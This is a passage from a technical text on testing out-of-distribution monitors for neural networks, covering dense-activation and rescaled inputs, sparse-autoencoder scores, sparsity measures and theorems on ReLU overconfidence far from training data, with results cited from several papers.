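Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve most of this problem by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers. Each gambler starts betting at a different time, so one who starts just after the shift still has a full share. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid growth of this order. In one experiment, where 8,000 clean ImageNet photographs came before corrupted ones, the new alarm took a median of 51 images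 to detect the change, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method. A tester should therefore place the start of the shift at several points in the stream, because a test that begins with shifted inputs doesn't measure this delay.

Some sequential methods add each new input to the reference sample. Kuang and Xia (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that this weakens the methods, because shifted inputs enter the sample after a change and make later shifted inputs look normal by comparison. The effect is worst when the change comes early, while the sample is still small. Kuang and Xia keep the reference sample fixed, as Liu and colleagues do.

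Kuang and Xia also show how a monitor can miss a change in scale. A common approach ranks each new score among the reference scores and bets on whether the ranks tend to be high or low. If the scores follow a normal distribution around zero and the shift multiplies them all by a constant greater than 1, very high and very low ranks both become more common, and equally so. The average rank therefore stays in the middle, and the monitor gains no evidence however long it runs. To detect this kind of shift, they add a second bet on the distance from the middle rank. For a scale factor of √10, its average signal is about 0.3 out of a possible 0.5.

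Even a second bet can detect the shift only if the score responds to it. In the toy model, rescaled inputs have exactly the same distribution of active counts as ordinary inputs, so no alarm based only on the count can detect them, whatever the batch size or betting rule.

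## Testing with dense-activation inputs

In the toy model, a dense-activation input has about 50 active features, compared with about five in an ordinary input. Active features have an average strength of 0.5 in both cases, so the network has to recover each feature despite much more interference.

### Interference grows while the signal stays the same

The interference on feature i is the sum of (w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>)f<sub>j</sub> over the other features. If the directions are random and have length 1, each overlap w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub> has mean 0 and variance 1/n in n dimensions, and the contributions of different features are uncorrelated. The variance of the interference is therefore

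$$\operatorname{Var}\Big[\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j\Big] = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} f_j^2 \approx \frac{\lVert f \rVert^2}{n}.$$

The toy model's hidden layer has 20 units. Raising the density from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the squared norm from 1.67 to 16.7, so typical interference grows from 0.29 to 0.91. A feature of average strength is larger than the interference on an ordinary input, but only about half as large as the interference on a dense one.

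| Density | Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.41 | 11% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 0.58 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.91 | 29% |

The values in the last column are based on the assumption that interference is normally distributed. Because that distribution is symmetric, the column also gives the share of active features of strength 0.5 whose readings fall below zero. At density 0.10, where the count alarm missed 45% of inputs, false readings are already more than twice as common as in training.

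Training can't remove much of this interference by arranging the directions better. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − n)/n on the total squared overlap of d directions of length 1 in n dimensions. For the toy model the bound is 400, while random directions average 495, so the best arrangement removes only about a fifth. A negative bias can suppress small false readings, but training fits that bias to ordinary levels of interference.

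Dense inputs can degrade nonlinear readouts the most. Shi and colleagues analyze two on/off features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, each active with probability p. They calculate that a ReLU readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 95% at density 0.05 and zero at density 0.5. The best linear readout explains half of the variance at any density, so it explains more than the ReLU readout above a density of one third.

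The tester also needs to know how much of the monitor's response comes from the size of the activity. Suppose a monitor has access only to the hidden layer and counts the readings above 0.5. It counts about 6.5 on an ordinary input, of which four are false, and about 40 on a dense input with ten times the squared norm. If the tester scales the dense input down to the ordinary norm, the interference returns to 0.29 and the features shrink to less than a third of their usual strength. The count is then about 8.6, which is hard to tell from 6.5 on a single input. The monitor would easily pass the test with the unscaled input but fail the size-matched test, even though both versions of the dense input have 50 active features.

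### How many features can be active at once

Theoretical results give some idea of how quickly a network runs out of capacity. They concern two tasks: recovering stored features from a layer, and computing new features from them, such as "A and B are both active", while inputs and outputs remain in superposition.

Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to k² to recover every feature within a fixed error on every input with up to k active features. A decoder that searches for the fewest active features that explain the activity needs a width roughly proportional to k, provided the feature directions are suitable.

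If no two directions overlap by more than μ and no strength exceeds 1, the interference from k active features is at most kμ. With the toy model's 100 directions in 20 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.20 or more, so this bound can guarantee an error below 0.5 for at most two active features. The network has no such guarantee even on ordinary inputs, but it can still read five active features reasonably well most of the time because the overlaps rarely all add up in the same direction.

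Computation is more demanding. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which each neuron connects to a random subset of inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. A readout estimates whether inputs A and B are both active by averaging the neurons connected to both, but other active inputs can also make those neurons fire. If each neuron connects to one input in 20, five unrelated active inputs make it fire 2% of the time, while 50 make it fire 72% of the time, which leaves little information about A and B in the average.

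*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a different construction that makes no errors. It computes N chosen pairwise ANDs with about √N log N neurons when only a constant number of inputs are active. Allowing up to k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order k2<sup>k</sup> log d, where d is the number of input features. With a million outputs, superposition reduces the number of neurons by a factor of about 1,000, and k2<sup>k</sup> alone exceeds that factor at eight active inputs.

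| Task | Growth in size with k active features | Increase from 5 to 10 active |
|---|---|---|
| Read all features with one linear map | nearly k² | 4 times |
| Read all features by a sparse search | k | 2 times |
| Run a sparse logic circuit | k² | 4 times |
| Compute chosen pairwise ANDs exactly | k2<sup>k</sup> | 64 times |

The table ignores constant and logarithmic factors. For the linear map, a nearly matching lower bound holds when k is small, so no design can avoid the growth. The other rows show what known methods require, and someone may find methods that require less.

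These results don't predict the density at which a particular trained network fails, because the constants are unknown and a trained network may tolerate errors that the results rule out. The tester should therefore measure the network's own error at each density tested and plot it beside the monitor's miss rate, since a miss does little harm at a density where the network still works.

### Typos and the number of active features

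Researchers have looked for the same effect in language models from the other direction, by shifting the input and counting the features that become active. Suresh and colleagues began by training a small GPT-2, an early type of language model, so that they could control everything it read. It had 25 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into units.

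They then put typos into a chosen share of the words, one per word. Each typo swapped two neighbouring characters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalisation. The number of different SAE features active in the sixth of eight layers rose almost linearly with the share of words with typos. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher than on clean text. The result is an average over 50 stories, each with 50 random placements of typos, and it varied little between placements.

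A good stress test needs a known cause, a graded strength and a clean control, and this experiment has all three. But it counts the different features active over the whole story. If each misspelled word activates a few unusual features in place of the usual ones, that count rises while the number active at any one character stays the same. A monitor that counts features one character at a time might measure an increase much smaller than 30%.

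A rise of 30% is also small compared with the tenfold increase in the toy model. When the toy density rises by 30%, from 0.05 to 0.065, the single-input count alarm misses 88% of inputs. The batch alarm, which sums the counts from 20 inputs and goes off at 120, catches the shift in about 83% of batches. Testers who want their results to apply to mild natural shifts should put several steps of the ladder around a 30% increase.

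Suresh and colleagues also tested a larger model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B, using an existing SAE on layer 19 of 32. They added typos to the questions of MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice test. With typos in only 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Accuracy also fell for two OpenAI models, whose internal activity the researchers could not inspect. It dropped from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano.

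The number of active features in Llama rose with the number of typos. On MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions that models have already seen, typos in 75% of the words raised the number of active features by 10.2% and lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. Just a few typos lowered accuracy more than this on MMLU, perhaps partly because they broke up wording that the model had memorised.

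Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious. That is plausible for the small model, whose training data contained no typos. Llama's training data surely contained many, and some of its extra features may correctly represent misspelled text. In that case, the count can still work as an alarm, but it doesn't show that the model has misinterpreted the question.

### The SAE energy score

Suresh and colleagues turn these observations into a monitor with their energy score F, which adds an error term and a feature term. The error term is the reconstruction error divided by its median on the training data, so it equals 1 for an input with a typical error. It responds to activity that the dictionary cannot reconstruct with any number of entries.

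The feature term adds up the strengths of the active features, weighted by their rarity in training. The weight is negative for features active on more than half of the training examples. For example, a feature active on 90% of the examples subtracts 2.2 times its strength, so the score rises when that feature is absent. Unlike a plain count, the score can therefore rise when some features are missing as well as when extra ones are active.

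The average score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words. Text in other styles also scored higher than the clean stories, averaging 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. These values seem inconsistent with a formula meant to put both terms on a similar scale. If the error term is near 1 on clean text, almost all of the score comes from the features. A tester should record the two terms separately because the total doesn't show which one caused an alarm.

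The score was a better detector than two common alternatives, entropy and the Mahalanobis distance. Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about its output, and the Mahalanobis distance uses activity from the same layer as the SAE.

| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
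| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When 80% of the words had typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average gave a false alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 0.2%. Raising it to three standard deviations cut the false alarm rate to 0.2% but increased the miss rate to 11.4%. The milder shift is much harder to detect. Its AUROC of 0.815 would mean missing about 65% of shifted texts at a false alarm rate of 5%, if the scores of clean and shifted texts followed normal distributions with equal spread.

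The correlation between the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance was −0.07 on the milder shift and 0.66 on the stronger one. Because the two scores were almost uncorrelated on the milder shift, using both may detect more weak shifts than using either alone, so the pair is worth testing.

Results were weaker on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. Successful jailbreaks activated more features in Llama than failed ones, but a detector based on the number of extra features correctly classified only 67.4% of the successful ones and 68.0% of the failed ones. The detector is of little use alone because it misclassifies about a third of each group.

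### Harder questions and sparser activity

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a change in the opposite direction in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*. They studied the last hidden state of language models, the activity vector from which a model predicts its next word or part of a word, and found that it becomes sparser as the task gets harder.

They did not use an SAE. Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is the share of the squared activity held by the largest k% of the vector's coordinates:

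$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k(h)} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^2},$$

where T<sub>k</sub>(h) contains those coordinates, ranked by absolute value. If all coordinates have the same size, the top 5% hold 5% of the energy. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, they hold about 28%. Higher values mean that fewer coordinates dominate. Multiplying the whole vector by a constant has no effect.

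Jin and colleagues varied difficulty in four ways, mostly with Qwen2.5, a family of open models.

| Kind of difficulty | What they changed | What happened in the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mathematics problems from level 1 to level 5 | All measures of sparsity followed the level, with correlations above 0.89 in size |
| Answer choices | 10, 15 or 20 options for the same question | Sparsity rose with each step in almost every subject |
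| Conflicting knowledge | A context that contradicts what the model has learned | Top-5% Energy rose by about 0.06 |
| Context length | About 8,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or word parts) | Sparsity rose in the final layers and barely changed in the middle ones |

The correlations of 0.89 appear to be based on averages over the five levels, because the effect is far weaker for individual problems. On DeepMath-103K, a larger set of mathematics problems, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.27 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was 0.13 for one with 3 billion, which means difficulty accounts for less than 2% of the variation in that model's score.

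The monitor would be almost useless as an alarm on single inputs, but pooling inputs into batches could help. Suppose the problems in a batch are one standard deviation harder than usual. To detect this with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the monitor would need batches of about 500 problems for the 3-billion-parameter model and 120 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

Jin and colleagues also compared contexts of varying strangeness. The top 5% of coordinates held 57% of the energy with a related statement before the question, 60% with a false statement, and 76% with a random word. The random word was also much shorter than the statements, so the comparison can't show whether strangeness or length made the activity sparser. A fair test would use random text as long as the statements.

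Their explanation is that a model develops denser activity for patterns it has learned well. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial facts linked by logical rules. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, Top-5% Energy rose from 0.275 to about 0.318 early in training, then fell to about 0.278 while accuracy stayed high. After 2,500 steps, activity was slightly sparser for facts outside the training set, with a Top-5% Energy of 0.301, than for memorised facts, at 0.296. Smaller models showed no clear pattern.

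This supports the explanation only weakly. The difference is half a percentage point. The hardest questions were also hard largely because several answers fitted the rules, so sparser activity might reflect ambiguity instead of unfamiliarity.

### How both results can be true

The findings need not conflict, because the two groups measured different things. An SAE can need more features to describe an activity vector even as the vector's energy moves into fewer coordinates. For example, a layer could have four coordinates and a dictionary that contains the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) and one direction along each axis.

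| Activity | Active features | Share of energy in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 25% |
| (3, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 82% |

The second vector has three times as many active features as the first, but its coordinates are sparser. Rotating the axes can change Top-k Energy but not the overlaps between feature directions. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features that each occupy one neuron. Rotating the feature directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost.

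The two groups also looked at different layers. Suresh and colleagues used layer 6 of 8 and layer 19 of 32, while Jin and colleagues used the last layer. When Jin and colleagues repeated their DeepMath measurement at layer 8 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation with Top-10% Energy changed from 0.27 to −0.09. Harder problems thus gave denser activity at that layer, in line with the SAE results, though the effect is very small.

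Finally, typos damage the text, whereas a mathematics problem can be harder without containing any errors. A model may activate many weak features for the possible readings of damaged text, and fewer, stronger features for a clean but difficult question. This explanation is speculative, because neither paper reports both measures on the same inputs. Anyone with an open model and an SAE could test it by computing the active count and Top-k Energy at several layers for both kinds of input.

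### An alarm for both directions

For now, a density monitor should raise an alarm when activity is either unusually dense or unusually sparse. In the toy model, the upper alarm goes off at ten or more active features and has a false alarm rate of 2.8%. Adding a lower alarm for inputs with no active features raises the total false alarm rate to 3.4%. At density 0.01, a fifth of the ordinary level, the lower alarm catches 37% of inputs.

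A more sensitive lower alarm, set to fire at zero or one active feature, catches 74% of inputs at density 0.01. It also causes 3.7% false alarms, so the tester has to move the upper alarm to 11 to keep the total under 5%. This raises the miss rate at density 0.10 from 45% to 58%. Operators who know which direction of shift matters more can divide the false alarms accordingly. Pooling inputs eases the tradeoff. Over 20 inputs at density 0.01, the expected total number of active features falls from 100 to 20, a drop that any sensible threshold would detect.

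The ladder then needs steps both below and above the ordinary density, because dense inputs alone can't show whether the lower alarm works.

### Detectors that fix the active count

An alarm based on the number of active features won't work for many SAE-based detectors, because they use top-k SAEs, which fix that number in advance. For this reason, Suresh and colleagues tested only SAEs with a penalty on total activity. They also excluded batch top-k SAEs, which fix the average number of active features over a batch.

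Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, prefer the top-k design. They object that an SAE with only a sparsity penalty may respond to an unfamiliar input with weak activity spread over many features, which hides the pattern they are looking for. But for a monitor that counts active features, this spread is the warning sign. The right SAE therefore depends on the score, and a tester should check which kind of SAE the monitor uses before interpreting a flat count as a miss.

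Oh and colleagues apply their SAE to a vision transformer, an image classifier that summarises each picture in one activity vector. For every class, they average the codes of the training images and keep the L features with the highest averages. They divide the strengths of these features by their sum, which gives a profile Q for the class and a profile P for a new image. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

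$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Unfamiliar images usually activated some of the main features of the class the network chose, but more weakly and evenly than real members of the class did. In an invented example, a class has the profile (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An image with the same profile scores 0, one with three equal strengths scores 0.24, and one that activates only the first feature scores 0.51. The score therefore rises when an image's profile is either flatter or more concentrated than the class profile, even though the SAE has fixed the total count.

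Karmacharya and colleagues benchmarked their cosine monitor, which also uses top-k SAEs, on two classifiers trained on ImageNet, using eight sets of images from outside the training classes. They reported miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Classifier and monitor | Average AUROC | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, SAE cosine | 92.4% | 26.4% |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 89.4% | 35.2% |
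| ResNet-50, SAE cosine | 89.6% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 74.0% | 57.8% |

Miss rates varied widely between datasets. On the vision transformer, the cosine monitor missed 3.5% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and 83.8% of the images in SSB-Hard, the most difficult set. On ResNet-50, VIM had an average AUROC of 89.3%, almost the same as the cosine monitor's, and a slightly lower miss rate of 29.3%.

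The best layer also varied with the type of image. Pictures of textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, while drawings and other renditions of familiar objects stood out most in the last layer. Density tests should also cover several layers, because Jin and colleagues found a reversal between layer 8 and the end of the network.

A cosine monitor that works well on unfamiliar images may still miss dense inputs. An average over many sparse codes is dense, so an input with too many active features can resemble it more closely than an ordinary input does. In the toy model, the average input has the same small value in all 100 positions. Its cosine with an ordinary input is about 0.19, and with a dense input about 0.61. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the cosine is too low would score dense inputs as more normal than ordinary ones. The effect should be weaker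 when each class has its own average and a few features dominate it, and a top-k SAE limits it further. It is still worth checking whether the cosine rises or falls along the density ladder.

### Choosing which features to activate together

Switching features on at random can break the rules about which features occur together, and this happens much more often as density grows. Suppose the toy model's 100 features include 20 separate pairs that never occur together. If the tester samples every feature independently, about one input in 20 breaks a rule at density 0.05. At density 0.5, the average input breaks five rules, and only about three inputs in 1,000 break none.

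Forbidden combinations can also distort the interference. Shi and colleagues point out that features that rarely occur together can share opposite directions with little harm, because they seldom interfere in training. Activating both at random causes interference through overlaps that training had no reason to remove. If two opposite features have strengths 0.8 and 0.5, the layer represents only the first, at strength 0.3. An input can thus become denser while the hidden activity becomes smaller, and a monitor of that layer may be less likely to flag it.

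One remedy is to combine ordinary inputs by activating every feature that is active in at least one of them. Combining ten toy inputs this way gives a density of 0.40. The combined input still follows rules such as "a golden retriever is also a dog", because any source input with the first feature also has the second. It can break exclusion rules, because one source may be indoors and another outdoors. The tester has to remove those conflicts separately and then measure the density again.

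A control with the ordinary number of active features helps to separate the effect of density from the effect of contradiction. The tester uses inputs with five active features, two of which exclude each other. If the monitor flags these as often as dense inputs, the contradiction alone is enough to explain the alarm. If it flags only the dense inputs, and still flags them when they obey the rules, it responds to density.

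In a trained network, the tester usually can't switch features on in the input, but can add their directions to the hidden activity instead. These directions often come from an SAE. If the monitor counts features with the same SAE, the test is nearly circular, because the tester is adding exactly what the monitor counts. Taking the directions from a second SAE, trained from different starting weights, makes the test fairer. Suresh and colleagues trained three SAEs that differed in this way and found nearly identical distributions of the energy score, although such SAEs generally learn different individual features. An alarm that depends on overall density should therefore still respond when the added directions come from another SAE.

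## Testing with rescaled inputs

A rescaled input has the same active features as the ordinary input it came from, in the same proportions, and only its size is unusual, so the alarm that counts active features missed 97% of the toy model's rescaled inputs. Some monitors do even worse because they score larger inputs as more normal.

### Why confidence rises with scale

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. Multiplying by a weight matrix also preserves the factor α. In a network with only these two steps and no biases (constants added at each layer), multiplying the input by α therefore multiplies every logit by α. The softmax function depends on the differences between logits, which are also multiplied by α.

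| Scale factor | Logits | Top probability | Logit energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.37 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | −2.4 |
| 3.16 | 6.3, 3.2, 0 | 0.96 | −6.4 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.99 | −10.0 |

In a bias-free network, any input that passes a monitor based on maximum softmax probability (MSP) also passes when scaled up by any factor. If the false alarm rate is 5%, the monitor misses at least 95% of scaled-up inputs, and its AUROC is below 0.5. Logit energy has the same defect here, since lower energy counts as more normal.

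### Hein's theorem

Most networks have biases, so their outputs do not scale exactly with the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost every input x still produces high confidence. As the scale factor α grows without limit, the probability of some class on αx tends to 1. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and max or average pooling.

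The proof divides the input space into linear regions. Within a region, every ReLU unit stays either on or off, so the network reduces to a single formula, f(x) = Vx + a. The regions are convex, and there are finitely many of them. Increasing α moves the input along a straight line away from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot come back to it, so the input eventually enters a last region and stays there. In that region the logit of class k is α(v<sub>k</sub> · x) + a<sub>k</sub>, where v<sub>k</sub> is the k-th row of V. If class c has the largest v<sub>k</sub> · x, its probability is

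$$p_c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq c} e^{-\alpha (v_c - v_k) \cdot x \,+\, a_k - a_c}} .$$

The constants a<sub>k</sub> stay fixed while the other term grows, so the sum shrinks to zero. The rate depends on the network. With two classes, equal constants and a lead of 0.1 per unit of the scale factor α, confidence reaches 99.9% at α ≈ 69.

The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in the final region. If the two leading classes had identical rows, the difference between their logits would stop growing and neither class could approach certainty. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, and they leave open how training could prevent them. A more practical limit is that the theorem requires unbounded inputs, while pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1.

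They therefore looked for the smallest scaling factor, at least 1, that gave 99.9% confidence on each of 10,000 images of uniform random noise. They then clipped the scaled pixels back to the range from 0 to 1 and counted the images that still gave more than 95% confidence. They repeated this for networks trained with ACET, their method for keeping confidence low on noise images and on the nearby variations that give the highest confidence.

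| Training data | Median factor, normal training | Confident after clipping | Median factor, ACET | Confident after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

The problem therefore also occurs with images that have valid pixel values, at least in normally trained networks. But clipping changes an image's pattern as well as its scale, because every pixel above the limit is set to the same value. A tester of an image classifier should run the series of rescaled inputs both with and without clipping and report the results separately.

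Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T. In a bias-free network, the only effect is that the input has to be T times larger to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that no such adjustment of the outputs can remove the problem.

### Replies to the theorem

One reply is to treat the weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian distribution on the weights and average the prediction over it. For two classes, with last-layer features φ, mean weights μ and weight covariance Σ, the top probability is approximately

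$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{|\mu \cdot \varphi|}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, \varphi^{\top} \Sigma\, \varphi}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}} .$$

Scaling the input up eventually makes the ratio's numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so the ratio levels off. Confidence far from the data provably stays below a bound less than 1, even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain.

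The bound can still be high. With a single feature whose weight has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the confidence levels off at 96%. A standard deviation of 2 lowers it to 83%, but more uncertainty about the weights also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs.

Kristiadi and colleagues' proof covers only two classes, so they tested networks with more classes on noise images multiplied by 2,000. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method lowered the average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% and raised the AUROC from 0.11 to 1.00. It failed on MNIST, where the average confidence was 99.9% and the AUROC was 0.10. A method that treats the weights of all layers as uncertain needs more computation but achieved an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST. They write that all the Bayesian methods perform well on inputs far from the training data, but the last-layer method's result on MNIST is a clear exception.

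Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, remove the confidence that the earlier method leaves. Some remains under that method because the output's variance grows with α², so its standard deviation grows only as fast as its mean. Their extension adds a random function with infinitely many ReLU features, which switch on at increasing distances from the data. The variance then grows with α³, and the ratio inside σ falls in proportion to 1/√α. With C classes, every class's probability tends to 1/C.

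This extension needs no retraining and leaves the mean of the network's output unchanged. The proof relies on approximations, including a linearised network, but in experiments the confidence reached the uniform level at fairly small scale factors. Applying the same idea to hidden layers also helped on standard OOD test sets. At a 5% false alarm rate, the average miss rate fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for a network trained on MNIST, but only from 69.5% to 63.0% for one trained on CIFAR-100.

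Another reply is to give the classifier an extra "none of these" class, trained on unrelated images. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compute this class's logit from the squares of the last-layer features, with positive weights, so that it outgrows all the other logits as the features grow. An ordinary extra class does not solve the problem, because its logit grows at the same rate as the others and any class can end up with the largest. They prove that with their method, PreLoad, no original class's probability can approach 1. They also prove that, in a ReLU network, the extra class eventually has the largest logit for almost every input as the input is scaled up.

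The table gives several methods' miss rates, at a false alarm rate of 5%, on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six more realistic test sets.

| Method | MNIST, scaled noise | MNIST, realistic sets | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, realistic sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 100% | 10.9% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Training for low confidence on unrelated images | 56.6% | 5.5% | 100% | 11.7% |
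| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | 0% | 47.7% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 0% | 3.3% | 20% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.6% | 0% | 6.0% |

The Gaussian mixture catches all the scaled noise but misses nearly half of the realistic images on MNIST, far more than the normally trained network does. Perfect detection of extremely rescaled inputs is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will detect milder shifts.

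The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five training runs. Its reported error of 20 points is what we would see if one run failed completely and the other four did not fail at all. The method's performance also depended on the direction of the shift. On MNIST it caught all the scaled noise, in which every pixel is positive, but missed 99.9% of images moved just as far in a random direction. A tester who only multiplies ordinary images would not find this gap.

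All these guarantees concern very large scale factors. Suppose a last-layer feature is typically 1, the right class's logit is 3 times the feature, and the "none of these" class's logit is 0.1 times the feature squared, minus 2. The "none of these" class overtakes the right class only when the feature reaches about 31, so the classifier remains confident at scale factors of 3 and 10. The tester therefore still has to run the ladder at realistic strengths, even if a network comes with a proof.

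### A bias that does not grow

Rescaling an input also affects the features inside a network. Suppose the toy model's decoder, ReLU(W<sup>⊤</sup>h + b), uses a bias b of −0.6 to suppress interference. Typical interference is 0.29 on an ordinary input, so it exceeds 0.6 for only about 2% of silent features (those with a true strength of zero). Multiplying the input by √10 raises typical interference to 0.91 but leaves the bias unchanged, so about 26% of silent features activate wrongly.

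| Scale factor | Typical interference | Silent features that fire | Active features that fire | Total firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 2% | 41% | 4 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 15% | 68% | 18 |
| 3.16 | 0.91 | 26% | 77% | 28 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 42% | 85% | 44 |

These figures again assume normally distributed interference. Scaling, unlike extra density, multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio is the same in every row. The errors come entirely from a bias that suits only one scale. With a bias of −1.9, the network would read the input scaled by √10 exactly as it reads ordinary inputs now.

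Whether the count alarm fails therefore depends on where it counts active features. At the input, an ordinary example and its rescaled copy both have about five. At the decoder's output, rescaling raises the count from about 4 to about 28, which an alarm would usually catch. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a negative encoder bias should respond similarly if the activations it receives still reflect the input's scale.

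### Normalisation removes the scale

Many networks contain layers that remove the scale of their input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activity and divides by its standard deviation, both computed across the units for one input. The activity (1, 1, 3, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). The activity (10, 10, 30, 30) becomes the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so any score computed from the normalised activity will be almost the same for both.

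Normalisation also protects the network. If the toy model restored the hidden layer to its ordinary size before applying the bias, only 2% of silent features would fire, whatever the scale of the input. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation bounds the logits, which stops confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1. But bounded logits can still be large, so a network with layer normalisation may well assign 99.9% confidence to its prediction on a meaningless input.

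In use, batch normalisation subtracts one constant stored during training and divides by another, so a scaled-up input remains scaled up. Rashid and colleagues point out that a network with batch normalisation can still become arbitrarily confident. The tester therefore has to know which kind of normalisation the network uses and whether it comes before or after the monitored layer.

Transformers complicate this test because each block typically reads a normalised copy of the running activity and adds its result to the unnormalised original. Suppose the running activity is (1, 0) and the next block adds (0, 1). The sum points 45° away from the original direction. If the tester first multiplies the activity by 10, the block's normalised input is unchanged and it still adds (0, 1), but the sum is now (10, 1), only about 6° from the original direction. Later blocks then have less influence on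 the answer. A monitor that reads this block's normalised input cannot detect the rescaling, even though it may change the network's answer. Testers of language models have to rescale hidden activity because text has no size to multiply.

Some scores do not depend on scale even without a normalisation layer, including the cosine score of Karmacharya and colleagues and the Top-k Energy of Jin and colleagues. An early version of *TERMon*, the monitor for small devices, was abandoned for this reason. It turned the monitored values into a short binary code that kept their direction but not their size. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 0.27% of house-number images, compared with 0.71% of ordinary images.

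| Score on activity that still carries the scale | Effect of scaling up |
|---|---|
| MSP | Usually looks more normal |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | Grows roughly with the square of the factor |
| Number of neurons outside their ranges | Rises |
| Active count without a bias | None |
| Active count after a negative bias | Rises |
| Cosine, Top-k Energy | None |

A network can also learn to ignore a change. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, describe feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs end up with the same features as familiar ones. Their classifier, DUQ, replaces the softmax with distances to one centre per class, so an input far from every centre gets a low score for every class. This fails if the earlier layers move an unfamiliar input close to a centre. To discourage that, they add a training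 penalty that keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input. They found the penalty essential in experiments but call their explanation of why it works speculative.

### When a monitor can safely ignore scale

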